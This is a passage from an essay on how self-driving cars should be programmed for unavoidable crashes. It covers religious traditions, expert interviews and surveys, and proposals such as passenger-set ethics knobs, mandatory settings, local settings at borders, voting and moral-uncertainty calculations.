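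Islamic law also has general maxims that apply to unavoidable harm. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s includes the rules that nobody may remove a harm by causing a similar one, and that people should choose the lesser of two evils. The first appears to forbid a car from swerving onto the pavement to spare someone in its lane. The second would let a sliding car hit one person instead of two when all three are already in danger. But under another rule in the code, individuals may have to suffer harm to prevent harm to the public, and a jurist would have to decide whether two pedestrians count as the public.

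Jewish law has a close parallel to the swerve. Rabbi Avraham Karelitz (d. 1953), known as the Hazon Ish, imagined an arrow flying towards a group of people. A bystander can deflect it, but it will then kill one person elsewhere. Earlier authorities had forbidden a group to hand over one of its members to killers to save the rest. Karelitz thought deflecting the arrow might be different, because it is essentially an act of rescue, but he left the question open.

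A Buddhist scripture, the *Skill in Means Sutra*, tells of a ship's captain who learns that a robber on board plans to murder 500 merchants. The captain kills the robber, partly to save the merchants and partly to spare the robber the suffering in later lives that would follow from such a crime. He expects to suffer in hell for the killing and accepts this. The story gives little support for sacrificing a pedestrian, since the robber was about to commit murder. It also makes the act depend on the captain's compassion and his willingness to suffer for it, neither of which a car has. Purves and colleagues make a similar argument about acting for the right reasons.

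Confucian texts address both rules and exceptions. Mencius, writing in the fourth century BC, accepted the rule that a man should not touch his brother's wife, but said that only a beast would let her drown rather than give her his hand. His word for this kind of discretion also means weighing on a scale. He also set limits to it, saying that the sages would not have killed one innocent person to gain an empire.

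Confucian ethics also gives people stronger duties to those close to them. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, a 2025 comparison of Chinese and American participants, describes closeness and status as the basic dimensions of duty in Confucian culture. Moral Machine could not detect this difference because its characters were all strangers to the respondent. Its team left out relatives partly because their earlier work had found that including relatives made little difference, but that work surveyed only Americans. A company's car has no family, though one could argue that its passengers are closer to it than a pedestrian is.

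### What people in the industry think

The people who build and regulate the cars disagree too. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts, of whom 33 had worked directly on automated vehicles and three were regulators. The interviewers described two crashes. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls into the road, and the car can either hit the boulder, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed a detail, such as the number of people or their ages, to see whether the expert would change their mind.

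Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases, and eight changed both answers. Another 11 wavered without settling on a new view. Six avoided the question, for example by insisting that the car would be able to brake.

Seventeen people gave the number of lives as a reason, though several added conditions. One thought a bus full of people might justify killing one person but set the bar "pretty high". Ten put the rules of the road first. Eight would not let the car mount the pavement however many people it was carrying, because the passengers had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One of them applied this even to children in the car, reasoning that their parents had accepted the risk for them.

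Five experts wanted to know whether the people at risk were good or valuable to society. On Moral Machine, only the criminal character goes as far. Three experts would always protect the occupant. Milford and colleagues link this preference to Sui's survey of 460 people. Respondents mostly favoured saving the larger group when only pedestrians were at risk, but were reluctant to sacrifice themselves for five others. So the same person can answer differently as a pedestrian and as a passenger.

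These numbers do not show how common each view is in the industry, because the interviewers recruited partly through personal contacts and did not ask everyone the same follow-up questions. Nearly all the experts worked in Western countries, so the study cannot show whether engineers in China, for example, would answer differently.

The interviews include people's reasons, which Moral Machine's clicks do not. Some of the disagreement about whether to spare the larger group was about facts. One expert would steer towards a single pedestrian because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another was less sure that the car should avoid a group, because it would not hit everyone in the group equally hard. Engineers could settle much of that disagreement with crash data, but no data could settle whether a passenger has accepted a risk that a pedestrian has not.

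## Who should settle the answer when people disagree

Some people conclude from such disagreements that there is no correct answer. Others think there may be one, but that nobody can prove it to everyone else. Either way, somebody has to decide what the car will do before it goes on the road. Who decides matters most where people with different values share a road, as they do at a border.

### Whether disagreement shows that there is no answer

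The inference from disagreement runs as follows:

1. People in different cultures give different answers about what a car should do in a no-win case.
2. If cultures give different answers to a moral question, the question has no correct answer.
3. So there is no correct answer about what the car should do.

The first premise is a form of *descriptive relativism*, a claim about what people believe. The Moral Machine data support only a weak version of it, since countries mostly prefer the same options but differ in how strongly they prefer them. The conclusion is about morality itself and resembles *metaethical relativism*, the view that a moral judgement can be true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. But a relativist would say that each culture has its own correct answer, not that there is none.

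The argument needs its second premise to get from disagreement to there being no correct answer, but that premise is false as a general claim. Doctors once disagreed about whether germs cause disease, even though there was a correct answer. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, take the Moral Machine results to suggest that no single ethical system could win universal acceptance. That may be true, but a system could be correct without everyone accepting it.

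J. L. Mackie gave the best defence of the inference from moral disagreement to the absence of objective values in 1977, in what he called the argument from relativity. His argument rests on what best explains the disagreement, not on the disagreement alone. Scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, but Mackie thought moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, and not the other way round. If ways of life explain moral beliefs, we don't need to suppose that some societies perceive moral facts well and others badly.

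One reply is that people often share a principle and disagree only because their circumstances differ, as when a broken traffic light makes crossing on red seem reasonable. Mackie expected this reply and answered that people often immediately judge particular acts right or wrong, without applying a shared principle. Another reply is that self-interest distorts moral judgement, so some disagreement would remain even if there were moral facts.

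This dispute is unresolved, but it matters less for cars than it seems to. People's ways of life could explain the moral beliefs that all cultures share just as well as the ones they disagree on. If Mackie is right, "do not run people over for fun" is no more objectively true than "hit one person instead of two", so his argument gives no special reason to think that no-win cases lack an answer.

Relativism would not help a designer decide what to do either, because the people in a crash may come from two cultures. Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that it is inconsistent to infer from relativism, as many people do, that each society should leave the others alone, because that is itself a moral rule meant to hold for all societies.

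### A car at a border

In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan online. They asked how cars should behave in a crash if every car had the same program. Among the British respondents, 55.3% wanted cars to save the most people, while 54.6% of the Japanese respondents wanted them to save the pedestrians.

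Imagine two neighbouring countries, A and B, whose residents think like the British and Japanese respondents. A car with three passengers loses its brakes near the border. It can either hit and kill a pedestrian or hit a wall, killing all three passengers. Most people in A would want it to hit the pedestrian, while most in B would want it to hit the wall.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

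Whether buyers choose the setting or a government imposes one, the result depends partly on which cars people are willing to use. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys of Americans on this question. The surveys had 1,928 participants in total, according to the version published in *Science* in 2016, which Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces with notes.

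In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In a second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to have other people drive one. When people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car from 1 to 100, the median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

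Participants also disliked the obvious remedy, a law requiring cars to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without regulation and 21 with such a law. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the law could delay the switch to safer cars and so cause more deaths than it prevented.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths a year if they drove every car, and automated cars would cause a tenth as many over the same distance. If 60% of cars are automated, human drivers cause 400 deaths and automated cars cause 60, or 460 in all. If a law about crashes cuts the automated share to 40%, human drivers alone cause 600. Total deaths would therefore rise even if the law prevented every death caused by automated cars. Milford and colleagues note that some researchers have argued for protecting passengers first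 on these grounds.

The calculation is no more reliable than the surveys, which paid people 25 cents to answer questions about cars that nobody could buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes to such a new subject might not last.

Later studies partly replicated this result. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Joo and Kim in which participants rated cars that minimise harm as more ethical and better for society, but their individual preferences differed. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of 580 people in China, who said they would pay more for a car that saved its occupants.

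Their own survey found a much smaller gap. In Britain, 55.3% thought all cars should save the most people and 45.7% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, slightly more people would buy a car that saved pedestrians than thought all cars should do so. But when British respondents imagined a young relative who would often ride in the car, the share who would buy one that saved its occupants rose from 23.4% to 57%. When the relative would often be on foot, 50% chose a car that saved pedestrians.

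Bonnefon's team had asked people to imagine being the passenger. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik told some participants that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. These participants then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and sacrifice its passenger and one that would not. The gap between their moral judgements and their spending disappeared.

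This shows that people will support the self-sacrificing car when they consider everyone's position, but it may not predict which car they would buy. When people are on foot, their safety depends much more on other people's cars than on their own. Remembering that they are sometimes pedestrians therefore gives them a selfish reason to want everyone else to have a self-sacrificing car, but not to buy one themselves.

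### Letting the passenger choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control that passengers set before a trip. At one end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, and at the other, it always saves its passengers. In the middle, everyone counts equally. If the passengers are not at risk, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

A finer version of the knob gives the passenger's life a weight *x* and another person's life a weight 1 − *x*, and the car takes the option with the lower weighted risk. Suppose *x* is 0.6. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, going straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although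 with equal weights it would still swerve.

The case for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills someone to save their own life may have a defence of necessity, but a programmer, who is in no danger, may not. Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence could apply again if the passenger makes the choice. The knob would also let people follow their own moral views, even if they might die as a result.

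Pedestrians bear the risk but have no say in how the knob is set. If a passenger sets *x* to 0.95, the car will choose a pedestrian's certain death over a 10% risk of death for the passenger, because 0.95 × 0.10 is more than 0.05 × 1. Contissa and colleagues reply that the law should limit selfishness and that insurers could charge selfish passengers more. They agree with Lin's argument in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (2014) that a manufacturer should share the liability if its knob allows an illegal choice. But a legal limit imposes a setting on everyone who would have chosen a more selfish one, and somebody has to decide what the limit is.

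Kirchmair argues that neither car makers nor private individuals may settle such matters. In his view, private people may make life-and-death decisions only in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake. Contissa and colleagues rely on the same exception, but someone who sets a knob before driving off is not yet in an emergency. The EU regulation already rules out the knob's selfish settings, because a car may not put its occupants first. Settings that favour people outside the car are easier to defend, since an adult who chooses them accepts a risk instead of imposing one, but that defence fails when a child is also in the car.

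With the knob, A and B do not need to agree on one rule for cars that cross the border. The car keeps its passengers' setting, hitting the wall if they chose self-sacrifice and the pedestrian otherwise. But most pedestrians in B want cars to spare people on foot, and whether a car did so would depend on its passengers' views.

### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that people would be better off if the law took this choice away from them. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example of three people in two cars, in which each person is equally likely to be in either car. The expected number of deaths is 1 if all cars minimise deaths and 1.5 if all cars protect their own passengers.

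These figures fit a crash between two cars, one carrying two people and the other carrying one. Everyone in one of the cars must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides which. Cars that minimise deaths always sacrifice the person who is alone. Selfish cars save their own occupants, so two people die half the time and one person dies the other half. On the same assumptions, the table gives the risk to one of the three people, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, when she is equally likely to be in any of the three seats.

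| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Selfish | **17%** | **50%** |

Whatever the others do, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. The same is true of everyone else, so they all choose it and each faces a 50% risk. If they had all chosen to minimise deaths, each would have faced a 33% risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that requires the death-minimising setting gives everyone the lower risk, so people have a self-interested reason to support it even if they disagree about ethics.

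However, the argument depends on everyone being equally likely to be alone. As with any rule that spares the larger group, people who usually travel alone bear more of the risk. If Johanna is alone more than half the time, her risk under the mandatory setting is above 50%, so she does better when everyone uses a selfish setting. Defenders of the law could offer people like her cheaper insurance. Pedestrians also gain from the law, since they have no setting of their own and cars on a selfish setting would always put them last.

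A second difficulty is that fewer people may buy the cars. In Britain, 74% of Takaguchi and colleagues' respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car when nobody had mentioned its program, but only 47% said so for the most popular single setting. In Japan, the figures were 82% and 60%. Takaguchi and colleagues infer that a choice of settings would get the most people into automated cars, though they did not ask how many would buy one with that choice. They also suggest a compromise, in which governments allow personal settings at first and impose a single setting once most human-driven cars are gone. This difficulty matters less for robotaxis, because passengers do not have to buy them.

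*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory ethics settings and concludes that cars should have none. But if every car without them brakes in its lane by default, that default works like a mandatory setting.

A mandatory setting will differ between countries if their laws differ. One worldwide rule to minimise deaths would make the car hit the pedestrian on both sides of the border, against the wishes of most people in country B. If each country makes its own rule and cars keep their home country's rule abroad, the prisoner's dilemma can return between countries. A country whose cars protect their passengers gives its citizens an advantage on foreign roads, so its neighbours have a reason to do the same.

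### Following local values

Another solution is for the car to change its setting when it crosses the border, just as it adopts a new speed limit. Takaguchi and colleagues think cars' programs may need to differ between countries according to each community's values. The car with no brakes would then hit the pedestrian in A and the wall in B.

It is hard to believe that the same three passengers deserve protection on one side of a border but not on the other. Defenders can reply that laws often change at borders, and that people on a given street can at least expect the same treatment from every car. This reply is convincing for conventions such as driving on the left, where any rule works if everyone follows it. It is less convincing for rules about whose life to save, because a pedestrian killed in A gains nothing from the fact that every other car there would have done the same.

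Local settings also match local values only partly. About 45% of the Japanese respondents did not choose to save pedestrians, and most of the variation in Moral Machine choices was within countries rather than between them. A national setting therefore overrides a large minority in each country. Governments also should not build certain local preferences into cars, such as a preference for sparing people of high status. Any scheme of local settings needs limits that apply everywhere and a rule that cars do not change settings during an emergency.

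### Putting it to a vote

A vote can be a fair way to decide even if the majority is wrong. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that when there are two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. People on the losing side still get an equal say, which they would not get if a company decided.

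With three options, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose a third of voters rank the settings "most lives, occupants, pedestrians", a third rank them "occupants, pedestrians, most lives", and a third rank them "pedestrians, most lives, occupants". Two-thirds then prefer saving the most lives to saving occupants, two-thirds prefer saving occupants to saving pedestrians, and two-thirds prefer saving pedestrians to saving the most lives. Whichever setting wins, two-thirds of voters would have preferred the same alternative, so the result may depend on who draws up the ballot.

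A more serious objection is that a majority can vote to put the risk on someone else. If motorists outnumber cyclists, giving everyone an equal vote could produce cars that swerve towards bicycles. The usual reply is to set basic rights first and let people vote only on what remains.

Voters also need to understand what they are choosing. Kirchmair warns that simply asking lay people in studies what would be right can be misleading. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, want the communities that live with self-driving vehicles to have a say in how they behave. They surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops about a self-driving bus. Workshop participants strongly suggested that such vehicles must always obey the rules of the road, but survey respondents wanted the bus to break a rule when the alternative was injuring someone. A vote held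 after people had discussed concrete cases would be better evidence of what they want than either result alone.

The border case also raises the question of who may vote. If A and B vote together, the larger country will probably win, and if they vote separately, they will end up with local settings again. They cannot vote on which method to use, because they would first have to decide who votes on that.

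### Rules that people can accept for different reasons

John Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, even when all of them are reasonable. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how they could still live under common laws. He answered that the most basic laws should rest on principles that people with different outlooks can each accept for their own reasons, and that citizens should defend those laws with reasons others could reasonably accept. Himmelreich has applied this idea to automated cars. He argues that programming them is a political problem as well as a moral one, because a company or government that finds the right answer may still lack the authority to impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

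A ban on ranking people by status is a good candidate for a principle that people with different moral views could share. A religious believer can accept it because everyone is equal before God, a Kantian because everyone has the same dignity, and a utilitarian because a ranking would cause fear and invite abuse. Among people who are already in danger, a rule to hit as few as possible might also win wide support, although Taurek would have objected.

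This approach may leave too few principles to steer a car. People in A can argue that three lives are more than one, while people in B can argue that the passengers accepted the risks of the car and the pedestrian did not. Each side can recognize the other's reason as a real one without finding it decisive. Shared principles would forbid the car to favor its own country's citizens on either side of the border, but they would not settle whether it should hit the wall.

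Defenders can accept this and leave the remaining choices to a vote. People in B who lose that vote would have reason to accept the result, because they had an equal say and the winning rule respects their basic rights. I think this combination is the strongest of the proposals. A parliament is better placed to carry it out than a car company. Two neighbouring parliaments could agree on the shared principles by treaty and leave the rest to each country.

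### Acting without knowing which theory is right

William MacAskill has asked what one person should do when unsure which moral theory is true. His proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and choose the act with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*,

EC(*A*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*A*)

where *p*ᵢ is the person's confidence in theory *i* and *v*ᵢ(*A*) is how good act *A* is according to that theory. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim recommended a similar approach to designers of self-driving cars in 2017.

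Suppose a designer is 60% confident that the car should minimise deaths and 40% confident that passengers who accepted a risk must not shift it onto someone who did not. The table shows how bad each path is, counting one death as 1, so a lower total is better. On the second theory, hitting the pedestrian is as bad as ten deaths.

| Path | Minimise deaths (60%) | Do not shift the risk (40%) | Expected badness |
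|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the pedestrian | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Hit the wall | 3 | 3 | **3.0** |

The car hits the wall, even though the designer thinks the other theory is more likely to be true. But this result depends on the figure of 10. If the figure were 5, the pedestrian path would score 2.6 and the car would take it. If it were 6, the two paths would tie. Neither theory gives this figure, because one doesn't count shifting a risk as a wrong and the other doesn't measure that wrong in deaths. If the second theory absolutely forbade hitting the pedestrian, treating it as infinitely bad, the car would hit the wall even if the designer were only 1% confident in that theory.

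MacAskill and others have suggested rescaling the theories so that each one's scores are equally spread out. With only two paths, this makes the gap between the paths' scores the same size on both theories, so the car follows the theory with 60% and hits the pedestrian. The designer then loses the information about how much is at stake on each theory, which is what made the method attractive.

Unless the designer treats local people's views as evidence about what is right, this calculation stays the same when the car crosses the border, and the car would do the same thing in A and B. People in B could fairly ask why the designer's confidence should decide the matter when theirs is different. The method is better suited to a legislator or voter who is unsure which setting to support.
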